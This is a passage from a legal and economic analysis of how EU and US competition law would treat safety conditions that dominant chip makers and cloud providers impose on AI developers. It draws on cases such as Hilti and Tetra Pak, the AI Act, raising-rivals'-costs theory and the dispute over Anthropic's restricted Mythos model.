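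Exclusion would be harder to prove. The European Commission says it may have to look more closely at a tie when the extra product is free and customers can easily get alternatives. Data-centre operators are also less likely than ordinary consumers to keep using a program just because it came with the machine. Requiring every buyer to use Nvidia's free, read-only agent would therefore be fairly safe for a chip maker. Requiring paid, closed software would be riskier, especially if the chip maker turned away operators who already used a competitor's tools, because those tools could then lose most of their customers.

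## Safety as a justification under European law

A dominant supplier whose safety condition would otherwise be an abuse can escape liability by proving that the condition was objectively justified. The European Commission accepts public safety as a possible justification, which US courts mostly do not. But since 1991, EU judges have held that a dominant firm should report dangerous products to the authorities instead of driving them off the market itself. This rule makes it hard for a chip maker or cloud provider to justify policing AI developers. It has the best chance of justifying a condition that protects its own systems, or one that applies a public standard and accepts any reasonable proof of compliance.

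### Hilti and the dangerous nails

The rule comes from *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), decided by the lower of the two EU courts, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). Hilti, a Liechtenstein company, was Europe's largest maker of nail guns for builders. Its guns fire nails using small explosive cartridges, which sit in plastic strips that Hilti had patented. Two British companies, Eurofix and Bauco, made nails that fitted Hilti's guns, but builders who bought those nails still needed Hilti's strips.

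Hilti used the strips to protect its sales of nails. It would sell strips to some customers only if they also bought the matching number of Hilti nails. It reduced discounts for customers who bought nails elsewhere, refused to honour the guarantee on guns used with other companies' nails, and got its Dutch dealer to stop supplying strips to Eurofix. British law entitled both competitors to a patent licence, but Hilti asked for about six times the fee that the patent authorities eventually set. In 1987 the Commission fined Hilti 6 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro).

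Hilti admitted most of this and said it was protecting builders. It produced laboratory reports that it said showed serious defects in the competing nails, and legal opinions on a manufacturer's duty of care when customers use its product with unsuitable parts. Eurofix answered with a study that found its nails no worse than Hilti's.

The judges rejected the defence because Hilti had never asked the British authorities to rule on whether the nails were dangerous. They did not decide which experts were right. Hilti said it had not complained because a complaint would have hurt its competitors more than its own conduct did. The judges replied that a ban would not have infringed any legitimate right of the competitors, while a refusal to ban the nails would have made Hilti's accusations hard to sustain. Because Britain had laws against dangerous products and officials to enforce them, the judges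 held that it was "clearly not the task" of a dominant firm to eliminate products that it considered dangerous, "rightly or wrongly".

The Commission had other evidence against Hilti. The company had told its salesmen not to put criticism of the competing nails in writing, and it had neither warned users nor contacted the other manufacturers. It also conceded that it had not chosen the least restrictive way to keep its guns safe. According to the legal research service Lexploria, Hilti's further appeal concerned market definition and the burden of proof, so the Court of Justice did not review the safety ruling.

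*Hilti* is stricter than the American cases about IBM's punched cards and International Salt's machines, in which the Supreme Court accepted that a firm could set technical standards for what customers used. Under *Hilti*, a dominant firm can lose even if its safety concerns are justified. But the reasoning depends on a public authority being able to deal with the danger. A compute supplier could argue that the rule shouldn't apply where no authority has the power to stop a reckless developer.

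### Milk cartons and an ulcer drug

The same court applied *Hilti* to food hygiene in *Tetra Pak v Commission* (1994, available on BAILII). Tetra Pak had about 90% of the European market for machines that fill long-life milk and juice cartons. It required customers to use only its own cartons, arguing that technical faults in such complicated packaging could cause serious problems for vulnerable people.

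Tetra Pak weakened this argument by telling the court that its American contracts contained no such requirement and that legislation protected public health in the United States. The judges held that it could have kept its machines hygienic by giving customers the specifications that cartons had to meet, as the Commission had already ordered. If another company's carton was still risky, Tetra Pak could turn to national authorities.

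The contracts contained other clauses relevant to AI monitoring, including rights to inspect customers' operations. Tetra Pak called these clauses normal business precautions. The court found that together they made customers completely dependent on Tetra Pak for the life of a machine. It also found that some could be abusive on their own because they gave Tetra Pak control over customers' activities. A chip maker that demands inspection rights should therefore limit them to what is necessary for its safety purpose.

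In 1998 AstraZeneca replaced capsules of its ulcer drug Losec with tablets and asked Denmark, Norway and Sweden to cancel the capsules' marketing authorisations. The cancellations stopped makers of generic copies from using a shorter approval procedure that relied on AstraZeneca's original test data. AstraZeneca later defended its requests on safety grounds, arguing that keeping the authorisations would have obliged it to keep monitoring the capsules for side effects.

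The General Court rejected this explanation in 2010 (the judgment is available from BAILII). AstraZeneca raised it for the first time in court, and its internal strategy documents never mentioned the burden of monitoring. It had also kept its authorisations in Germany, where the monitoring rules were stricter. UNCTAD's *AstraZeneca AB & AstraZeneca plc v European Commission* reports that the Court of Justice upheld the finding of abuse in 2012. A chip maker that cited safety to justify a rule in one country but ignored the same danger elsewhere would face a similar problem.

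### What the supplier has to prove

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) divide objective justification into two defences. The firm must show either that its conduct was necessary for a legitimate aim ("objective necessity") or that it produced benefits for consumers that made up for the harm to competition (the "efficiency defence"). Both are also relevant when a customer complains of unfair terms rather than exclusion.

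The firm has the burden of proof, partly because it knows best why it acted. It needs convincing arguments and evidence. Vague or theoretical claims are not enough, and neither are its own commercial interests alone. The Commission must then assess whether the justification holds. A chip maker would therefore want records, made when it adopted the rule, of the threat, the alternatives it considered and its reasons for rejecting them.

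The aim can be commercial, such as protecting the security of the firm's own services, or in the public interest, such as health or product safety. In footnote 432, the Commission explains that a public-interest aim can count as genuine and objectively defined if it has been set by legislation, "soft law" (official guidance or codes that are not legally binding) or an impartial standardisation process. The footnote does not expressly exclude other aims, but a supplier that relies on its own theory of AI risk would find it harder to show that its aim qualifies.

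The Commission then repeats the rule from *Hilti* and extends it, saying that a dominant firm is not responsible for making other companies obey the law. On this view, a chip maker could not justify cutting off a developer merely by proving that the developer had broken a safety law.

The conduct must also be proportionate, so the defence fails if the firm could have achieved the same aim by means that restrict competition less. In *Hilti*, the firm could have complained to the authorities, and in *Tetra Pak*, it could have published a specification. The Commission would probably ask whether a compute supplier could have done either.

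In another footnote, the Commission leaves open the possibility that conduct that is not anticompetitive by nature falls outside Article 102 altogether if a legitimate public-interest objective justifies it. This could help a supplier defend a carefully limited safety rule, but the supplier would still need to explain why it was the right body to impose the rule.

### Protecting a service or policing its users

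In the Android Auto case, *Alphabet and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice (CJEU) accepted platform security as a possible reason for refusing access. By the same reasoning, a dominant cloud provider could refuse to run a program likely to break into other customers' machines. The danger would arise on the provider's own system, and the provider would not have to rely on an authority to secure its servers.

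A supplier that invokes safety as a justification must prove the danger. Google raised security concerns only in December 2018, after its first refusal, according to Arnold & Porter's *CJEU Prelim Ruling Art 102 TFEU Alphabet and Google v AGCM* (2025). Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the competition authority's decision against Google, as Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision* reports.

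A safety condition must also be no broader than the danger it addresses. In the CJEU's *Google LLC, Alphabet Inc v European Commission* (2026), Google defended its ban on unapproved versions of Android by arguing that incompatible versions threatened the quality of the whole system. The General Court had found that this argument did not address the ban's effect on phones without Google's apps, the only effect the Commission had objected to. The CJEU left that finding in place because it hears appeals only on points of law and Google was mostly disputing facts.

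Most catastrophic AI risks fall outside the supplier's system. A model can help someone make a biological weapon even if the cloud servers that trained it work properly. A supplier that refuses to train such a model is protecting third parties from its customer, so it must rely on the public interest and address *Hilti*.

Some cases fall between the two. A customer that launches cyberattacks from rented servers harms other people, but it may also cause networks to block the provider's traffic. A chip maker is less closely connected to the harm than a cloud provider, since it has usually sold the machine. Even a close connection is not enough, because Hilti's safety argument failed although its competitors were supplying nails for Hilti's own guns.

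### Which terms could rest on the AI Act

The EU's AI Act provides much of the legislation and soft law that a supplier could cite. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. These developers must all keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it uses.

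The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that explains how developers can comply. Independent experts drafted it, and its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The code is the best example of soft law that a supplier could use under footnote 432. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would probably give stronger support. But those bodies have focused more on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, than on the dangers of the most advanced models.

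| Supplier's term | Closest public rule | What the rule does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The code asks for a written framework, with a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | Demanding one from developers of smaller models |
| Outside evaluation | The code asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions | Making the supplier the evaluator |
| Incident reporting | The Act requires reports to the Commission's AI Office | Sending the reports to the supplier |
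| Security monitoring | The Act requires adequate security for models with systemic risk | Insisting on the supplier's own tool |
| Chip location verification | US export controls require some checks | Tracking chips that no export rule covers |

A dominant chip maker should not make a voluntary code compulsory by selling only to its signatories. The Act allows developers to comply by other adequate means, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. Requiring a signature would take away a choice that the legislators left open. The supplier could instead accept the code, an equivalent framework or an independent assessment.

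A supplier that relies on the Act to show that its aim is legitimate faces another difficulty, because the Act makes a public authority responsible for enforcement. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Under *Hilti*, the supplier would have to explain why it cut off a developer when it could have informed the AI Office.

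The best answer would be to identify something the authority cannot do in time. The Act mainly covers models that developers put on the EU market, so it may not reach a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use. A cloud provider might also discover an attack that will start within hours. A short suspension while the AI Office investigates would probably be easier to justify than a permanent ban, because it would leave the final decision to the authority.

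Export controls give firmer support for refusing to supply when they prohibit the sale. The European Commission accepts that obeying a public ban on selling dangerous substances to certain customers may justify a refusal. Refusing to ship chips without a required export licence is similar. But the Commission's example leaves open whether a foreign ban counts, and EU courts have not decided how far a chip maker could rely on US export law against a European buyer. The supplier would also need a separate justification for any check that goes beyond what the law requires.

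### Averting a catastrophe as an efficiency

The efficiency defence gives a supplier another way to count the benefits of safety. The Commission sets four conditions, all of which the supplier must meet:

1. The conduct must produce real benefits.
2. Those benefits must make up for the harm to competition and consumers.
3. The conduct must be necessary to achieve them.
4. Effective competition must survive.

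The first condition is the hardest for a supplier that claims to have reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. The supplier must specify the benefit, explain how its rule produces that benefit and quantify it where reasonably possible. The Commission looks for evidence such as internal documents, expert studies and past examples, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to calculate how much a safety framework helps. If precise figures are practically impossible, the supplier can describe the benefit in detail and estimate its size, but the benefit must still be verifiable and must normally result directly from the supplier's conduct.

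Benefits that arrive later also count for less, because the supplier must discount them. Suppose a rule that might avert a disaster has an expected benefit of €1 billion. If the disaster would happen in 20 years, a 5% annual discount rate reduces the benefit to about €377 million, and a 3% rate reduces it to about €554 million. The result depends more on the estimate of the risk, which the supplier could hardly prove, than on the discount rate.

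A supplier could object that people benefit from lower risk immediately, just as insurance is valuable before an accident. That is a reasonable argument against heavy discounting, but the reduction in risk is still hard to verify, and the Commission refuses to count effects it cannot predict with enough certainty.

The second condition is more favourable to the supplier than US law. The Commission can count collective benefits outside the market, such as cleaner air, if the people harmed by the conduct substantially overlap with those who benefit. A catastrophe would threaten almost everyone, including the people who buy and use AI. But the supplier can count only the share of the benefit that goes to the consumers it has harmed. If a quarter of the people protected use services that run on its chips, and the benefit is spread evenly, €377 million becomes about €94 million. A 1% price increase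 on €10 billion of chips would cancel that out, because it would cost buyers €100 million. The Commission's examples of collective benefits come from environmental policy, so it is uncertain whether it would treat catastrophic risk the same way.

Under the third condition, the supplier must show that realistic alternatives would work significantly less well. It would have to explain, for example, why it needed to exclude a chip that met a published security standard. The Commission does not expect the supplier to consider purely theoretical alternatives.

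The fourth condition is hard to meet for a supplier with a very large market share. A rule that removed all or most of its remaining competitors would fail the condition, however much safety it provided. The Commission also thinks the defence is highly unlikely to succeed when market power is very high, because the firm has little reason to pass its gains on to customers. This reasoning makes sense for cost savings but applies poorly to catastrophes, since a chip maker cannot keep the benefit of a lower risk to itself. It can still charge more for chips once its competitors have gone, so some of the Commission's concern remains.

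As under US law, a supplier would do better to rely on benefits to its own customers. For example, records from the first year of a rule could show how many stolen chips the rule had helped to recover.

### The examples under both systems

The practical result is often similar in the US and the EU, but for different reasons. US courts mostly refuse to count a safety benefit that does not improve competition or the product. The European Commission will consider such a benefit, but it asks why the supplier, rather than a public authority, should provide it. A dominant firm also bears a heavier burden of proof in the EU, where it must prove each part of its defence. In the US, the plaintiff must prove that the harm outweighs a valid justification.

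In example A, the chip maker could base its demand for a safety framework on the code of practice if it limited the demand to models with systemic risk. It would have to accept equivalent frameworks and could not treat a developer's breach of the AI Act as sufficient reason to stop supply. Location checks that help the chip maker comply with export law are easier to defend than checks on every AI chip in the building. If it accepted only its own signature format, *Tetra Pak* would be as serious an obstacle as *IBM* is in the US.

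In example B, the cloud provider could justify suspending a competing developer whose model was about to attack its servers. It would find it much harder to justify cutting off the developer because it had read the developer's test results and decided that the model was dangerous to the public. The Act directs incident reports to the AI Office, and an independent evaluator would again be a less restrictive option. Under *European Superleague*, any justification would be very unlikely to succeed if the provider gave itself unchecked power to decide which competitors could reach the market.

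To protect its hardware, the chip maker in example C could require monitoring and set a technical standard that any tool could meet. If outside companies needed an interface to build such a tool, the chip maker should answer their requests promptly, because the Commission treats failure to answer a request for compatibility as possible evidence that a refusal had no objective justification. If publishing the full details of the interface would help thieves, the chip maker could share those details confidentially with qualified software companies, which would be less restrictive than requiring every buyer to use the chip maker's own program.

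## How safety terms can shut out rivals, and how to tell

A safety term can weaken a supplier's competitors at almost no cost to the supplier, even if every buyer must meet it. US courts often look for exclusion by asking whether a monopolist gave up profit. This helps little in a chip shortage, because a supplier that refuses one buyer can sell to the next. Large clusters of advanced chips were still scarce in late 2026. It is more useful to compare how the supplier treats its own business and its competitors, and to ask whether customers get worse or more expensive products.

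### Raising rivals' costs

The textbook way to drive out a competitor is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until its competitors leave and then raises its prices. This is risky because the losses come first and the gains may never arrive. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a safer strategy. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can immediately raise its own price or win their customers, even if they stay in the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes competitors but costs the firm behind it almost nothing.

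They modelled a market in which one large firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. If the large firm keeps its output constant, their equations imply that the price rises by

Δp = Δc ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × f)]

Here Δc is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, and s is the large firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by e% and the small firms expand their output by f%. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the large firm's average cost does.

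Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip maker has 80% of the market, e is 0.5 and f is 2. A safety standard that adds $900 to the cost of each competing chip then raises the market price by $400, so the chip maker gains if the standard costs it less than $400 a chip. If its share were 50%, the price would rise by $600 because competitors would supply more of the market, but the chip maker would earn the increase on fewer chips.

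The formula covers only costs that grow with output. A fixed cost, such as a yearly audit, doesn't push up prices in this way, but it can make small firms leave the market or deter new ones from entering.

*Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) turned the idea into a legal test. Under it, a court would ask whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether this lets the firm raise its own prices. Liebeler, a critic, saw this as a new way to handle competitors' complaints that someone had made it harder for them to do business, after the Supreme Court had moved towards requiring harm to competition itself. The worry is fair, because ordinary competition also raises rivals' costs. For example, a chip maker that hires the best engineers makes engineers more expensive for everyone. But the question about prices should filter out many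 of the weaker complaints.

### Five routes to exclusion

The simplest route is a compliance cost that is the same for every buyer. Suppose a supplier's safety condition requires a programme of testing and security that costs $20 million a year. These figures are illustrative:

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute budget | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Cost of the programme | $20 million | $20 million |
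| Share of the budget | 0.2% | 10% |

The cost would barely affect the large developer, but the small one would have to raise more money or give up a tenth of its compute. If a second supplier demanded a different programme at the same price, the shares would double to 0.4% for the large developer and 20% for the small one. Suppliers could avoid the duplication by accepting each other's audits. They could also apply the condition only to large orders, as in example A.

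An uneven burden doesn't prove that the supplier meant to exclude anyone. Testing a model for dangerous abilities may cost about the same whoever developed it, and a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The uneven burden also mainly helps large developers, and a chip maker gains from that only if it owns part of one, sells models of its own, or expects them to buy more chips than the developers they displace.

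A supplier can also set a standard that only its own product meets, like the signature format that AMD's and Google's chips could not produce. The supplier has already paid to design the feature, while its competitors would have to redesign their chips and wait for the next generation to include it.

Uneven enforcement, such as leniency towards a developer in which the supplier holds a stake, is harder to detect. Outsiders can rarely check for it if the supplier doesn't write its rules down. Nvidia reportedly gave cloud companies its limit on Chinese business orally, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* adds that a whitelist cut the number of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. Nvidia also reviews neocloud projects for location, timing, financing and planned customers, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Says AI Demand Still Outstrips Supply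 Despite Export Controls*. None of this is evidence that Nvidia favoured companies it had invested in, but a supplier that can refuse customers on so many grounds could cite a legitimate one to hide an anticompetitive reason.

A supplier can also exclude a developer by taking a long time to approve it. New orders for Nvidia's B300 chips take 26 to 40 weeks to ship, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed in *PC Gamers Face Another Price Squeeze as NVIDIA Slashes Gaming GPU Supply* (Leon, 2026). If a developer had to pass a ten-week safety review before it could order, it would wait 36 to 50 weeks in total. A competitor that the supplier approved in a day would get its chips more than two months earlier.

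The last way safety terms can shut out rivals is by giving the supplier information about them. The cloud provider in example B could use a rival's test results to release its own product first, or to cut its prices the week the rival releases. This reduces the rival's revenue more than it raises its costs, but *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard* (Salop, 2006) counts both as exclusion. Sharing test results could also make AI less safe, because a developer that has to show them to a competitor has a reason to run fewer tests.

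Safety terms may shut out a rival even if they affect only one or two developers. Courts usually ask what share of a market a restraint closes off. Truth on the Market's *Wright Is Right and Price-Cost Safe Harbors Are Wrong* (2013) argues that when a competitor loses access to something it needs, courts should instead ask whether its costs rise. Losing a single critical supplier can be enough to raise them.

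### When exclusion pays

A supplier profits from excluding a developer if it gains more through its own AI models or its stakes in AI companies than it loses by refusing the sale.

Suppose a developer wants to buy $200 million of chips, on which the chip maker would earn $140 million. The chip maker owns 10% of a competing developer. If the chip maker's refusal to sell sets the first developer back, the competing developer earns an extra $500 million, of which the chip maker's share is $50 million. These figures are also illustrative.

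| What happens to the refused chips | Lost on the chips | Gained through the stake | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys them | $140 million | $50 million | −$90 million |
| Another buyer takes them at 10% off | $20 million | $50 million | +$30 million |
| Another buyer takes them at full price | $0 | $50 million | +$50 million |

If a chip maker has unsold chips, shutting out a rival is a bad investment because it loses the sale. When chips are rationed, the chips it refuses to sell to the rival go to the next buyer in the queue, so it loses nothing and any downstream gain is profit. The total amount of compute in use doesn't fall either, so any harm comes from who gets the compute.

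In the last row of the table, the chip maker sacrifices no profit by refusing the developer. The same would be true if it owned no stake in any developer and had refused out of sincere fear about safety. A test that looks for sacrificed profit therefore can't distinguish the two refusals during a shortage, which is also when excluding a developer costs the chip maker the least.

Salop thinks the problem is more general, because a firm that raises its rivals' costs often earns the money back at once and so may never have a period of losses for a court to find. He points out that, under the Supreme Court's test for predatory pricing, a monopolist could burn down a competitor's factory as long as it paid the arsonist little and kept its own prices above cost. He would let courts consider sacrificed profit as evidence but not require it. Hovenkamp similarly argues that the refusals to deal most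 likely to exclude competitors are the least likely to satisfy the courts' current rules of proof.

If the chip maker owned the whole competing business, it would gain the full $500 million, and the refusal would be profitable even if the chips went unsold. Example B is closer to that case because the cloud provider develops its own models.

### Whether chips were still scarce in late 2026

Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware. MarketBeat reports that she said "We still need more" at a later investor discussion. She had earlier predicted that supply would remain a bottleneck through at least Nvidia's 2028 financial year, which starts in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand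 Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the gap between supply and demand that Nvidia expects next year at roughly $100 billion.

Customers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage than a supplier's own statements, because a supplier has reasons to tell investors that it can't keep up with demand. Amazon used to pay for Nvidia racks after installing them but now pays on receipt. In August it paid for about $5 billion of racks this way, and some went into warehouses until data centres had enough electricity. TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason*, which relays the story from Business Insider, says Amazon changed its policy because it had to compete harder for scarce supplies. It also quotes an analyst who thinks Nvidia is pushing customers to buy more than they need. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that Microsoft's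 cloud business had been short of computing power for years and that outside companies were late in delivering some of the capacity it had ordered.

The evidence from rental prices is more mixed. An index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* put the hourly price of a B300 chip at $4.55 in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, still 58% higher than a year before. The November fall came as new US export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant to rent to Chinese companies.

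IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now* cites another estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networking. Musk knows the market but has an interest in it, since his company SpaceX rents out compute and was looking for more to rent. Some AI companies were also trying to resell capacity they had over-ordered. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* suggests the reselling may reflect poor distribution more than weak demand, since price indices had stayed fairly stable.

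Large clusters therefore look scarce, and small blocks less so. A supplier that turned away a developer planning to train a leading model could probably sell the same capacity to someone else without a discount. One that turned away a start-up seeking 1,000 chips might have to accept a lower price, though in the example above even a 10% discount left the exclusion profitable. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes growing questions about a glut in 2027. If there is a glut, the profit-sacrifice test will become more useful.

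### Four tests for telling exclusion from safety

Economists and lawyers have proposed several ways to identify exclusion, and each makes different mistakes about safety conditions.

Under the "no economic sense" test, a court condemns conduct only if the conduct would have made no business sense without its tendency to reduce competition. Salop treats this as a variant of the profit-sacrifice test, and it shares that test's weakness in a shortage. Applied literally, the "no economic sense" test could also condemn a supplier that left chips unsold out of sincere concern about safety.

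The as-efficient competitor test is used to judge whether conduct could drive out a competitor as efficient as the dominant firm. It was designed for pricing cases, where a court can compare prices with the dominant firm's own costs. European authorities used it in their long case against Intel, which the Commission fined €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers. The EU courts annulled the rebate finding, finally in 2024, but left standing a separate finding that Intel had paid companies to delay products, as the OECD notes. The test works badly for fixed compliance costs. A competitor as efficient as a very large firm is usually very large too and can easily afford $20 million, so a court could miss the exclusion of every start-up.

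Under the consumer harm test, which Salop prefers, a court asks whether the conduct leaves customers paying more or getting less. The court judges this by what was foreseeable at the time, so a supplier would not be liable just because its rule turned out to harm customers. Even burning down a competitor's factory might pass the test if many equally efficient competitors could expand and keep prices from rising. The test requires more evidence than the others, and it does not clearly count the deaths of non-customers in an AI catastrophe.

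A discrimination test compares how the supplier treats its own business, and companies it part-owns, with how it treats their competitors. It is the easiest test to apply, since most of the evidence is in the supplier's records. But a supplier can treat everyone equally and still exclude rivals, as the $20 million programme does. Salop and Scheffman showed that a large firm can gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs equally, if newcomers can't easily enter the market and buyers will pay almost any price.

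| | No economic sense | As-efficient competitor | Consumer harm | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** safety framework and location checks | Lawful, because the checks help with export rules and cost little | Lawful, even if small developers leave | Probably lawful while many developers remain | Lawful unless the chip maker excuses a company it part-owns |
| **B:** rivals hand over test results and risk suspension | Lawful if another customer takes the machines | Unlawful if it shuts out a developer as capable as the provider | Depends on how many strong developers remain | Unlawful unless the provider's own models face the same test |
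| **C:** compulsory monitoring software | Lawful if it prevents theft, doubtful if buyers already have equally good tools | Unlawful if it shuts out an equally good tool | Depends on whether monitoring becomes worse or more expensive | Unlawful if outside tools face a harder test than the chip maker's own |

Courts can use more than one of these tests. For safety conditions, it would make sense to check first whether the supplier discriminated, then consider consumer harm if it treated everyone alike. A sacrificed sale would be useful extra evidence if the supplier had chips to spare, but the absence of a sacrificed sale should count for very little during a shortage.

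The decisive evidence differs between the examples. In example A, the most useful document would be a list of every buyer the chip maker turned away or exempted from the rule, with the size of each order, the reason, and any stake the chip maker held in the buyer or its competitors. Compliance costs would also matter, because if most of the refused developers were small and could have met a cheaper version of the rule, the chip maker would have to explain why it didn't offer one.

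In example B, a court would want the access logs. If the provider's model developers had opened a rival's test results, the contract's safety language would hardly matter. The court could also compare how long the provider took to approve its own models and its rivals', and find out who got the machines after a rival was suspended. If the provider used them to train its next model, it benefited from the extra computing power as well as from the rival's loss of access.

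An engineer could probably answer the main question in example C by running the chip maker's software and a competing tool against the same simulated thefts. If the competing tool caught just as many, better theft detection would not explain the requirement. Comparing sales of outside tools before and after the requirement would show how much business their makers had lost.

### The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model

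In 2026, critics accused Anthropic of exclusion after it restricted an AI model on safety grounds. The arguments would be much the same if a supplier restricted compute.

According to Alberto (2026) in *Kayfable*, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public, citing serious risk. It gave the model to more than 40 companies through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix security flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, as well as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

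Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that this might violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. The partners shared technical information with one another, and companies outside the group could not get the model. Google could fix its browser before competing browser makers had the same chance. The partners included CrowdStrike but not smaller security companies, OpenAI, Meta or Oracle, and it was unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. Singh accepted that the security risks were real but recalled that OpenAI had once called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and that the large-scale harms never came. She wanted the companies to ask the Justice Department for a formal opinion, which could limit how long the exclusivity lasted and stop partners from using the model to improve their products.

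Anthropic explained that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws by itself. *Project Glasswing*, a summary based on Anthropic's technical report on the model, describes this ability as valuable for defence but dangerous if broadly available. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the antitrust argument directly, but in May it loosened the restrictions by letting partners share the flaws they found with outside security teams, open-source developers and the public, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, had objected to contracts that stopped companies from warning others about urgent risks.

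By June the programme had grown from 40 members to about 200. This could mean the first list was narrower than safety required, or that Anthropic needed time to check who could be trusted. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* says that the exact criteria for access were still unknown, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its promised access after a US export order.

A second complaint followed the public release in June of Fable 5, a model of the same class. It performed worse for customers who were building their own AI software or hardware, and Anthropic agreed to notify them only after protests. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, the official reason was to stop foreign adversaries and rival labs from using the model to improve their own technology. Developers suspected that Anthropic wanted to keep its best technology for products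 that compete with theirs, such as Claude Code. This restriction is harder to defend on safety grounds than the first, because holding back rival labs is a commercial aim unless those labs would do something dangerous with the improved technology.

Singh's strongest argument is about the agreements among the partners. Anthropic's own choice of customers would fall under section 2, where a plaintiff would struggle to prove monopoly power because, as Tech Brew reports, OpenAI and Mistral were already offering similar models to large organisations.

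The profit-sacrifice test would be misleading here too. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos, which could be part of a plan to exclude competitors but is just as consistent with real fear of attacks. The selection criteria, the applications Anthropic rejected, and records of what partners did with the model would be much better evidence. If Anthropic had rejected an application from a browser maker with a good security record while serving Google, the safety explanation would be doubtful.

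## What existing and proposed antitrust exemptions say about one firm acting alone

No current federal antitrust exemption would protect a chip maker or cloud provider that sets a safety condition on its own. Congress wrote most exemptions for firms that act together, and courts read them narrowly. The main AI proposal of 2026, the Banks-Schiff bill, also requires at least two firms. But a gap in its wording might let a dominant supplier gain protection by putting its safety condition in a contract.

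An exemption would help a supplier acting alone only if it applied to conduct by a single firm and covered claims under section 2 as well as section 1.

### Joint research and cyber threats

In 1984 Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to reassure companies that feared antitrust suits over joint research. It protects "any person in making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture", and a joint venture needs at least two participants. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual losses instead of three times as much. In 2004 Congress extended these protections to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

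The law firm Holland & Knight describes this as only partial protection for AI developers that want to slow down together. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act excludes agreements to restrict output.

The Act covers section 2 claims, but its promise of a rule-of-reason analysis adds little because courts don't condemn a single firm's conduct per se. The limit on damages could help a chip maker that developed a verification standard with AMD, but it would not help if the chip maker later decided alone to refuse buyers that ignored the standard, because that decision would fall outside the joint venture.

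The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives a full antitrust exemption to "2 or more private entities" that exchange technical information about cyber threats, or help each other stop them, for cybersecurity purposes. Under another clause, the Act does not permit monopolizing, boycotting or price-fixing. A cloud provider can therefore warn a competitor about an attack coming from a customer's servers, but if the provider then cuts off the customer, the Act gives it no defence to a monopolization claim.

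The Act is in force, but only until December 11, 2026. It expired in September 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions. A February extension ran to September 30 (ABA Banking Journal, *Congress reauthorizes private-public cybersecurity framework*, 2026), and a stopgap measure then moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

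Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Government funding also runs out after December 11. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* says another stopgap seems inevitable, though party leaders had not agreed on one by November 30.

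### Defence agreements and insurance

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act comes closest to protecting a supplier's refusal to sell. It lets the President or a designated agency bring companies together to make a "voluntary agreement" that serves national defence. Anyone who carries out an approved agreement has a defence to any civil or criminal antitrust action, including one under section 2. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

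Suppose the government organized an agreement among chip makers and cloud companies not to supply developers that failed a security test. A supplier that turned such a developer away could rely on section 708 if it proved that the refusal fell within the agreement. Officials would have to supervise the agreement actively, and the Attorney General would have to find beforehand that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Section 708 would not protect a supplier that set and applied its own condition without the government.

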